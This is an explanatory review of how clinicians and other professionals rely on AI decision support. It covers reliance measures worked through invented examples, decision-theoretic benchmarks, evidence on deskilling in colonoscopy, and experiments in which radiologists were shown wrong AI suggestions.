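# How Expertise, Culture and Domain Shape Human Reliance on AI in Healthcare and Other Safety-Critical Work

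## What reliance on AI advice is and how it is measured

Reliance on AI advice means acting on what an AI system recommends. For example, a program may mark a suspicious spot on a scan for a radiologist, or a computer may propose a route to a pilot. Software that recommends an answer or action but leaves the decision to a person is called a decision support system. People follow these systems to very different degrees. Since the 1980s, researchers in psychology, engineering and medicine have studied who accepts wrong advice, who rejects correct advice, and under what conditions.

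Much of this research concerns safety-critical work. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines an industry as safety-critical if safety is paramount and a failure may kill or seriously injure people, badly damage the environment, or harm equipment or property. Its examples are construction, healthcare, energy, aviation, space and transport. The definition is based on the possible consequences of an error, so it can apply to a laboratory as well as a cockpit.

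### One wrong suggestion and the terms for it

A pathologist looks at an image of tissue and estimates what percentage of the cells are tumour cells, to judge whether the sample has enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25 per cent. If the estimate is too high, an unsuitable sample may be tested, the result may be falsely negative, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

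In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated 20 images alone and, two weeks later, estimated the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was a working cell detector that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In 38 of the 560 aided decisions, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25 per cent line moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. For example, a pathologist might first put a sample at 20 per cent, correctly judging it too low for the test, then see an AI estimate of 40 and answer 35.

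That pathologist relied on the system. Reliance is a behaviour, so an observer can identify it from the decision. This case was over-reliance because the advice was wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the person can tell the two apart, since nobody can reject an error they have no way of noticing.

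Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. The pathologist may have trusted the software, or may have had a low opinion of it but been in a hurry. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending because of a bad experience with it. The judge still bases a sentence on its score because no alternative is available or because the score takes away some of the responsibility.

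Automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking, is one possible cause of over-reliance. The pathologist may have stopped looking at the cells once a number appeared, which would be automation bias, or may have looked again carefully and agreed with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 errors in their study as an "automation bias rate" of 7 per cent, as is usual in medical research, but a count of changed answers cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

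Complacency is when an operator checks an automatic system too seldom because it has always worked. This can happen when the system is giving no advice and no decision is due. Many writers do not distinguish complacency from automation bias. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes them, in its history of the field, as two names for a single phenomenon.

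Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount an algorithm's advice despite evidence that the advice is good. The name comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who described in 2015 how people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of several sources of under-reliance, along with overconfidence in one's own ability and a general discomfort with machines. A doctor who overrules a correct suggestion may therefore be confident in their own judgment rather than averse to algorithms.

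### Two kinds of error, from the cockpit to the clinic

The study of automation bias began in aviation, as computers took over more of the work of flying. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s for crews and other operators who relied on an automatic cue instead of looking at the evidence themselves. Researchers in this field distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is a wrong action that a person takes because the system advised it, like the pathologist's answer of 35. An omission error is a failure to take a needed action because the system did not prompt it, as when a crew misses a fault because no warning light came on.

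Errors of commission and omission both occur in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies both terms to clinical practice but defines commission more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite holding information that contradicts it. The clearest example of omission involves older software that marks suspicious spots on X-ray images. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts from such software led image readers to miss cancers they had found without it, because unmarked areas looked safe.

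In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", terms that are still in use. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people working with it. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues gathered studies from several medical specialties and counted how often clinicians gave up a correct judgment for a wrong suggestion. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the rates ran from 6 to 11 per cent, and a meta-analysis found that faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26 per cent.

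These figures come mostly from conventional software, but the tendency has carried over to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that systems that write fluent prose worsen this bias, since assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. However, the review found no study that had tested this directly.

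### Answer, advice, answer

Most experiments on reliance use a procedure that psychologists developed to study how people take advice from one another. Eckhardt and colleagues trace it to Sniezek and Buckley, who called it the judge-advisor system in 1995. The participant, as judge, answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. In experiments on AI advice, the advisor is software. If the correct answer is known, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be marked right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns for each case.

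Researchers need a person's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, because they can observe reliance only when the two differ. When a doctor and an AI system both call a scan normal, the doctor may have followed the AI or reached the same conclusion independently.

A common variant shows the advice from the start and asks for a single decision. This is closer to many workplaces, where the software's finding is already on the screen when the clinician opens the case. It also avoids a side effect of the standard procedure, which makes people think about the case before they see the advice and may leave them reluctant to change their answer. However, researchers can't easily tell whether the advice influenced people or they would have made the same decision anyway, unless a comparison group works through the same cases without advice.

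The pathology experiment falls between the two, because two weeks passed between the first and final answers, which kept the experts from relying on memory of their first estimates. But no group estimated the images twice without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation, since pathologists are known to disagree on this task.

Neither version is well suited to measuring omission errors, because both give advice on every case and an omission error requires a case where the system gives none. To measure these errors, the researcher has to include findings that the software does not flag and count how many people miss them, preferably with a comparison group that works without the software.

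### The measures, worked through eight decisions

The table below is an invented record of one pathologist's work on eight samples. All figures are percentages of tumour cells. An answer counts as right if it falls on the same side of 25 per cent as the true percentage, the rule that Rosbach and colleagues used. Sample E is the case described earlier.

| Sample | Truth | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | First, advice, final | Weight of advice |
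|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 40 | 35 | right, right, right | 0.50 |
| B | 15 | 20 | 10 | 15 | right, right, right | 0.50 |
| C | 35 | 20 | 40 | 35 | wrong, right, right | 0.75 |
| D | 30 | 15 | 35 | 20 | wrong, right, wrong | 0.25 |
| E | 15 | 20 | 40 | 35 | right, wrong, wrong | 0.75 |
| F | 10 | 15 | 35 | 15 | right, wrong, right | 0.00 |
| G | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | right, wrong, right | 0.50 |
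| H | 20 | 30 | 40 | 35 | wrong, wrong, wrong | 0.50 |

The usual measures, applied to these eight decisions, come out as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final answers / all decisions | 5/8 = 63% |
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice / all decisions | 5/8 = 63% |
| Switch rate | switches to the advice / all decisions | 2/8 = 25% |
| Switch rate, disagreements only | switches to the advice / decisions where first answer and advice differed | 2/5 = 40% |
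| Agreement with wrong advice | final answers that match wrong advice / all cases of wrong advice | 2/4 = 50% |
| Rejection of right advice | final answers that go against right advice / all cases of right advice | 1/4 = 25% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers put right after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice | 1/2 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice | 2/3 = 67% |
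| Weight of advice, average | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | 0.47 |

Accuracy is the easiest measure to collect but the least informative. The pathologist was right on five samples both before and after seeing the advice, so accuracy stayed the same. But the pathologist had corrected a wrong answer on sample C and changed a right answer to a wrong one on sample E.

The switch rate is the share of decisions in which a person changes a first answer after seeing advice. It counts changes to a right answer and changes to a wrong one alike. The rate also depends on which decisions are included in the total. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) includes only those in which the first answer and the advice differed, because a person can't switch to advice they already agree with. Dividing by all decisions gives a lower figure for the same behaviour. In the pathology experiment,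 the experts crossed the 25 per cent line to the AI's side 67 times, which is 12 per cent of all 560 decisions. Of those switches, 29 were to the right side and 38 to the wrong one.

**Weight of advice** suits numerical answers. It is the distance a person moved from their first answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between that first answer and the advice. In sample E, it is (35 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 from general research on advice-taking, and 0.54 from a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI support. Weight of advice also captures changes that a switch rate misses, as in sample G, where the pathologist moved halfway towards a badly wrong figure but stayed just on the correct side of the cutoff.

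The formula also divides by zero when the first answer equals the advice, so those cases have to be excluded. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative value, and one who overshoots it gets a value above 1. Many researchers clip such values to 0 or 1. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies in that range, dividing the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still remaining to the advice. Their average was 0.51. But this version ignores direction. Someone who starts at 20, sees advice of 40 and retreats to 10 scores −0.5 on the ordinary formula and 0.25 on the adjusted one, as if they had partly followed the advice. As a check, the researchers also fitted a regression that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The two counted almost equally, with weights of 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for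 the AI's.

None of these figures separates good reliance from bad, which requires scoring responses to right and wrong advice separately. The simplest way is to calculate the share of wrong advice that people followed and the share of right advice that they rejected. This method has a weakness in cases like Sample H, where the pathologist and the AI were wrong in the same direction from the beginning, but the result still counts as over-reliance.

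*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that leave such cases out. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, among those where the person started wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where they started right and the advice was wrong. A perfect score on both would mean following every useful correction and no harmful one. Having two measures is useful when a design change moves them in opposite directions, which a single overall score could hide. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with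 no explanation.

When people see the advice before answering, they give no first answer, so the pair cannot be computed. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts decisions by whether the person adhered to the advice or overrode it, and by whether the advice was right. In the invented record, the person adhered to right advice in three cases (A, B, C), overrode right advice in one (D), adhered to wrong advice in two (E, H) and avoided an error by overriding wrong advice in two (F, G).

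*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used this scoring in an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI was right about three listings in four. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each verdict. The second group made the correct decision 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent in the first. It followed right advice more often (77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent, compared with 43.8), although across the experiment's four groups the differences on wrong advice were too small to tell from chance. The second group's higher score is not enough to show better judgment, because agreeing more often with an AI that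 is usually right also raises the share of correct decisions.

### Current practice

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. In 20, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice; in four, some of them in papers with more than one experiment, participants saw the advice from the start. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies, followed by over-reliance in 13, relative AI reliance in ten and relative self-reliance in nine. Only eight measured under-reliance, which fits Raees and Papangelis's complaint that researchers worry more about people following bad advice than about people ignoring good advice. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices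 at the task.

The choice of measure reflects different ideas of what reliance is. Ten studies took what the reviewers call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues to assess how far the technology dominates the person, for better or worse. The scheme has a name for each of the eight patterns.

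Over-reliance can be calculated in several ways. For the eight samples above, it is 50 per cent if one counts agreement with wrong advice. It is 33 per cent if one counts the correct first answers that were abandoned after wrong advice, as a share of all correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice. The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same abandoned answers by all initial disagreements, which gives 20 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues divide them by all decisions, which gives 13 per cent. The pathologist's behaviour is identical in each case, so two published rates are comparable only if their denominators match. The formulas also need checking, because the appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review inverts the fraction for the weight of advice.

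All these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. But much current AI advice can be partly right. A language model may write a page about a patient that gives the correct diagnosis but gets one of the drug doses wrong. In a study of intensive care by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors often accepted part of an AI treatment plan, rejected another part or put off acting on it. Raees and Papangelis describe measures for such open-ended output as highly underexplored.

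### Why a survey of trust cannot stand in for observed reliance

Asking people whether they trust a system is easier than recording hundreds of decisions, and Bach and colleagues found that studies in safety-critical industries mostly measure users' perceptions, trust and attitudes. These measures can misrepresent reliance, because the evidence is that how much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it.

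The most direct test is *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026). Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short patient descriptions each, with an AI diagnosis and recommendation that was wrong in 11 of the 21. The participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was correct only after they had rated it. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower, so on average they sensed a difference, but they still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct recommendations, though that count includes 26 cases in which they ran out of time.

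The accept-or-reject decisions show that rating bad advice lower did little to protect these clinicians from accepting it. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that they adjusted their trust sensibly to the quality of the advice. The 50 per cent figure should not be applied to a hospital ward, because the participants came from a paid online panel, nobody checked their licences and no patient was at risk. The averages also do not prove that individuals recognised an error and accepted it anyway. The gap between the two measures is still hard to dismiss, because one of the three rating questions was directly about acting on the advice.

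Other studies find that trust and reliance are weakly or negatively related. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with AI support, participants who trusted the system more followed its advice more often overall, but trust accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so. Within each of the three groups for which the study gives separate figures, the correlation was negative, though in one group it was too weak to distinguish from chance. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they used AI heavily despite trusting it little, and consulted human experts less although they trusted them more.

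Relying on AI advice without fully trusting it can be rational. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or explore what it can do. A nurse at the end of a shift may accept a suggestion she only half believes because she doesn't have the ten minutes it would take to check it. A trust questionnaire measures how much she believes the suggestion, but not the lack of time that led her to accept it.

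## When relying more is the right choice

A person who is less accurate than an AI system can have good reason to follow its advice, even when they have time to check it. Still, researchers often treat heavy reliance by beginners as a fault. Raees and Papangelis write that people who lack expertise in a task tend to "(inappropriately) rely more heavily on AI advice". They also argue that it is inappropriate to follow a highly accurate system in every case, even where this improves results, because users who do so are merely complying.

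### The inference from heavy reliance to bias

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Novices follow AI advice more often than experts do.
2. People who follow more advice also follow more wrong advice.
3. People who follow more wrong advice are more biased.
4. So novices are more biased than experts.

The first premise has some experimental support, for instance among radiologists reading mammograms. The second holds for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, but not for those who follow advice more often because they recognise more of the good advice.

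The argument fails at the third premise. A bias is a departure from the decision a person should have made with the information she had. Counting only the wrong suggestions she accepted ignores what she would have lost by rejecting correct ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting contradiction. In some experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the advice too little. Yet when researchers break down the errors, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

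To address this problem, Fok and Weld (2023) distinguished two ways to judge a person's decision to accept AI advice. "Outcome-graded" reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and "strategy-graded" reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

### A novice, an expert and one AI system

Suppose an AI system judges whether a scan shows cancer and is right in 85 of every 100 cases. A novice working alone is right in 65 and an expert in 90. Neither can tell when the AI's advice is wrong, so neither has any basis for choosing which cases to follow it on.

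The novice scores highest if she always follows the AI's suggestions. She then accepts all 15 wrong ones, the worst possible rate of over-reliance, but still scores 85, which is 20 points higher than she scores alone. The expert should never follow the AI, because that would lower his score by 5 points.

Now suppose each can spot some of the AI's errors. The task has only two possible answers, so anyone who recognises a suggestion as wrong also knows the right answer.

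| Per 100 cases | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right when working alone | 65 | 90 |
| Right when always following the AI | 85 | 85 |
| AI errors spotted, out of 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Right when following except on spotted errors | 88 | 94 |
| Right suggestions rejected by mistake, out of 85 | 4 | 2 |
| Right after these mistakes | 84 | 92 |

If neither makes mistakes when overriding the AI, the novice gains 3 points over always following it and 23 over working alone. The expert now also does best by using the AI, and gains 4 points over working alone. He benefits only if he spots more than 5 of the 15 errors. The novice still accepts 12 of the 15 wrong suggestions (80 per cent), and the expert accepts 6 (40 per cent). A researcher who compared only those rates would call the novice twice as over-reliant, although both reject every wrong suggestion they can spot.

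Real people also reject good advice by mistake. In the last row of the table, the novice catches 3 errors but rejects 4 correct suggestions, so she scores one point lower than if she had followed every suggestion. With an AI this accurate, overriding improves accuracy only if a person rejects wrong advice at more than 5.7 times (85 divided by 15) the rate at which she rejects correct advice. Telling a novice to be more critical of the AI can therefore make her less accurate.

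### Following too often and following on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general measure. What they call a person's reliance level is the switch rate among disagreements. They compare four scores:

- **R₀**, the baseline, is the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI or never following it.
- **R**, the benchmark, is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better one.
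- **Rᵐ** is the best score anyone could reach at the reliance level the person actually showed.
- **B** is the person's actual score.

The person's loss is R − B, which Rᵐ divides into two parts. Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀), comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀), comes from following it in the wrong cases.

To illustrate the split, suppose the novice and the AI from the example disagree on 40 of 100 scans. The AI is right on 30 of these and the novice on 10. They are both right on another 55 and both wrong on the remaining 5. Eight of the 40 disputed scans are blurred, and the AI is right on only two of those, while the novice is right on six. A rational decision-maker would keep the novice's answer on the eight blurred scans and follow the AI on the other 32, for a score of 89 out of 100. The table compares two novices who choose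 differently.

| | Follows on all 40 | Follows on 32, including all 8 blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 100% | 80% |
| Actual score (B) | 85 | 79 |
| Best score at that level (Rᵐ) | 85 | 89 |
| Points lost through reliance level | 4 | 0 |
| Points lost through poor discrimination | 0 | 10 |

The second novice follows the AI exactly as often as the rational decision-maker and still does worse than the first, who follows it every time. (To get the losses as Guo and colleagues define them, divide the points by 4, the distance from baseline to benchmark.)

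Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a much more accurate AI. Participants scored below the AI alone in every condition, and even perfectly rational use of their own answers would have added very little to the AI's. Another experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used law school admission test questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People followed the AI more often than the benchmark, and Bansal and colleagues had suggested that over-reliance was why explanations brought no improvement. Guo and colleagues found that the excess reliance barely lowered performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so relying less in general would have helped these participants little.

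In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before they saw the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it from the start.

The framework covers only choices between two answers, so it does not fit numerical estimates like the pathologists'. It also assumes that the rational decision-maker can use every clue in the case, including those a novice has not learned to read. By this standard, the novice who follows the AI on all 40 scans over-relies, even if she cannot see that blurred images are a problem. The benchmark shows how much decisions could improve with better training or a better display. Whether the novice used poor judgment depends on how she compares with a rational decision-maker who has only the clues she can use.

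### Costs, shared errors, changing systems and the duty to check

Accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, though few doctors would. Suppose 20 of the 100 scans show cancer. The AI's 15 errors are 9 missed cancers and 6 false alarms, while the novice's 35 errors are 3 missed cancers and 32 false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's errors add up to 96 units of harm and the novice's to only 62, so she should not simply follow it. The AI's errors do more harm than hers whenever a miss is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule for when to rely on AI therefore can't be based on accuracy alone. The benchmark still works because Guo and colleagues define it in terms of payoffs, which can give each kind of error any weight.

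An experiment on lung cancer shows that relying too little on AI can lead to missed cancers. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans. Those who had AI input only while diagnosing were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those without AI, but the share of actual cancers they caught was 9 percentage points lower. They missed some of those cancers because they followed the AI too little. They went against correct advice 23 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in a group that had also trained with the AI. The group that had also trained with the AI caught at least as many cancers as the novices without AI.

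Another objection is that the person and the AI may make the same errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the value of the AI's signal alone from the joint value of the AI's and the human's signals, and argues that the joint value is usually the one that matters for assistance. The AI can never correct the expert if his 10 errors all fall among the AI's 15, but if none do, a perfect judge of their disagreements would get every case right. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the example, the novice and the AI are both wrong in 5 of the 60 cases where they agree, or 8 per cent. If she shared all of the AI's errors, they would both be wrong in 15 of 80, or 19 per cent. Shared errors don't change which of the two fixed policies is better, since that depends only on who is more accurate.

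If every novice in a department follows the same system, however, they all make the same 15 errors and a second opinion is worthless. He and colleagues tested for this by simulating panels of three, in which the third person broke ties. Without AI, panels were 6 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent. With AI input during diagnosis, the shortfall was 2 points. But these novices did not copy the AI, and they rejected about two-thirds of its wrong suggestions.

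The worked example also assumes that people know how accurate the AI is. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians, who see one alert at a time, had not noticed how inaccurate it was.

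A user who is unsure how accurate an AI is may still do better by following it. A novice who is right 65 per cent of the time, and thinks a system equally likely to be right 85 or 55 per cent of the time, should follow it because its expected accuracy is 70 per cent. Noticing a change in its accuracy is harder. If the AI's accuracy fell from 85 to 60 per cent and its errors were independent of the user's, the expert would disagree with it on 42 per cent of cases instead of 22. The novice's disagreement would rise only from 40 to 47 per cent, which she could easily miss. The people with most reason to follow an AI are therefore also the least able to tell when they should stop, so the hospital has to measure the AI's accuracy for them.

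Clinicians also have a duty to check the AI's recommendations. A hospital that asks a doctor to read a scan alongside an AI may want an independent opinion, and a doctor who always follows the AI does not provide one. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for disregarding a right one.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI's output should be one reason among others, not a replacement for a person's judgment, even where the AI is more accurate. This suits experts, who have useful evidence to add. But if a novice rejects good advice more often than she catches bad advice, weighing the evidence properly gives her own opinion almost no influence, so the result looks the same as deference. She can still meet the duty to use her own judgment by recording her own reading first and then submitting the AI's answer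 where they differ, so that a senior colleague can review the disagreements. If she skips a check that her job requires, she has breached a duty, which is a separate fault from bias.

### Loss of skill through AI use

The most serious objection to relying more on AI is that a policy that gives the best score today may later leave a person less able to work without the AI or catch its errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then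 used it or not depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, still below the original unaided rate.

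The study was not randomised across the two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and examinations at the centres rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested this increase in workload as an alternative explanation. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill, and they may instead have paid less attention on days without the AI.

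Two later studies found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. This study is the closer comparison with Poland because its doctors alternated between working with and without AI. The alternation also makes the result hard to interpret, as the team concedes in *Reply to Henry and East*, because skills learned with the AI may have carried over to work without it.

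Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The odds ratio was 0.93, and its confidence interval (0.76 to 1.12) excludes a fall as large as the Polish one (0.69), though the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. They had also gained well over a year of practice in the meantime, which could hide a loss of skill.

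On this evidence, a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is possible but unproven. The benchmark can still account for it. If heavy use lowers unaided accuracy by 6 points and leaves accuracy with the AI unchanged, the novice from the example, who gains 20 points with the AI, is still more accurate overall than if she had never used it, unless it is unavailable in more than 77 per cent of her cases. The expert, who gains only 2 points after his mistakes in overriding the AI are counted, becomes less accurate overall once it is unavailable in more than 25 per cent of his.

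For a trainee, the greater loss could be the skill she never acquires. If she always follows the AI, she stays at 85, while an expert with the same AI reaches 92. But novices can learn while using AI. In a second experiment by He and colleagues, novices who had AI input for their first 15 scans were 10 percentage points more accurate on the next 15, which they diagnosed without AI, than novices who had never had AI input. Unlike a trainee who copies every answer, these novices had to work out their own diagnosis from the AI's input, and He and colleagues think this effort is probably what taught them.

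## Skill at the task and reliance in medicine

The novice and the expert in the worked example differed in how often each was right without help, and both rates were known. Researchers who study real clinicians often don't have that number, so they use years in the profession, specialty or qualifications instead and report the result as an effect of "experience" or "expertise". A clinician can have many years in the profession, a specialty or a qualification without being good at the task.

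### Seniority, specialty and skill

Seniority is time spent in the profession. Specialty is the field a person trained in. Task expertise is skill at the decision itself, which can be measured directly by giving people a set of cases without AI and counting their correct answers. A radiologist who has read brain scans for twenty years has both seniority and a specialty, but she may still read mammograms (breast X-rays) less accurately than a junior colleague who has just spent three months in a breast clinic.

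Swedish data show that seniority and skill can be only loosely connected. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 medical students and primary-care physicians to diagnose middle-ear disease from photographs of eardrums. Without help, the students got 64 per cent right. Physicians with up to five years of clinical work got 61 per cent, those with six to ten years 64 per cent, and those with eleven or more 69 per cent. All the students had finished their ear, nose and throat course, which may be why they did as well as physicians with up to ten years of clinical work.

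A qualification can be just as poor a guide to skill. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians who had completed their medical training with trainees. Both groups read children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Without AI, the qualified clinicians were right 68 per cent of the time and the trainees 65 per cent.

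Researchers can measure task expertise more accurately by asking people about their practice at the task. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, an experiment on mammograms, recorded how much and how recently each radiologist had classified such images. The researchers asked separately about AI tools because a senior radiologist had warned them that many colleagues had bad memories of older detection software.

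### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known experiment on how experience affects responses to wrong advice is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide on the next step in care. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

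| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the radiology society that published the study, says that experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, saw their accuracy "fall from 82% to 45.5%". They scored 82 per cent on mammograms where the AI's suggestions were right and 45.5 per cent on other mammograms where the suggestions were wrong. Neither figure measures their accuracy without AI, so the 37-point difference does not show how much accuracy they lose to a faulty AI compared with working alone, although people often read it that way.

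The gap therefore reflects how much right suggestions helped, how much wrong ones hurt, and how much harder the 12 images with wrong suggestions were. If those images were difficult, inexperienced radiologists would have scored badly on them anyway.

Dratsch and colleagues also report more direct evidence that the juniors followed the AI more. The average score for bias towards suggestions that were too high was 4.0 in the inexperienced group, 2.4 in the moderately experienced group and 1.2 in the very experienced group.

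Pesapane and colleagues also found that less experienced radiologists were misled by AI more often. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, each read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with AI. The researchers had shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the readers. When the AI's recommendation came first, the least experienced pair followed the altered ones 41.7 per cent of the time and the most experienced pair 30.0 per cent. When it came after a first reading, the least experienced pair wrongly revised their answers in 38.3 per cent of the altered cases and the most experienced pair in 28.3 per cent.

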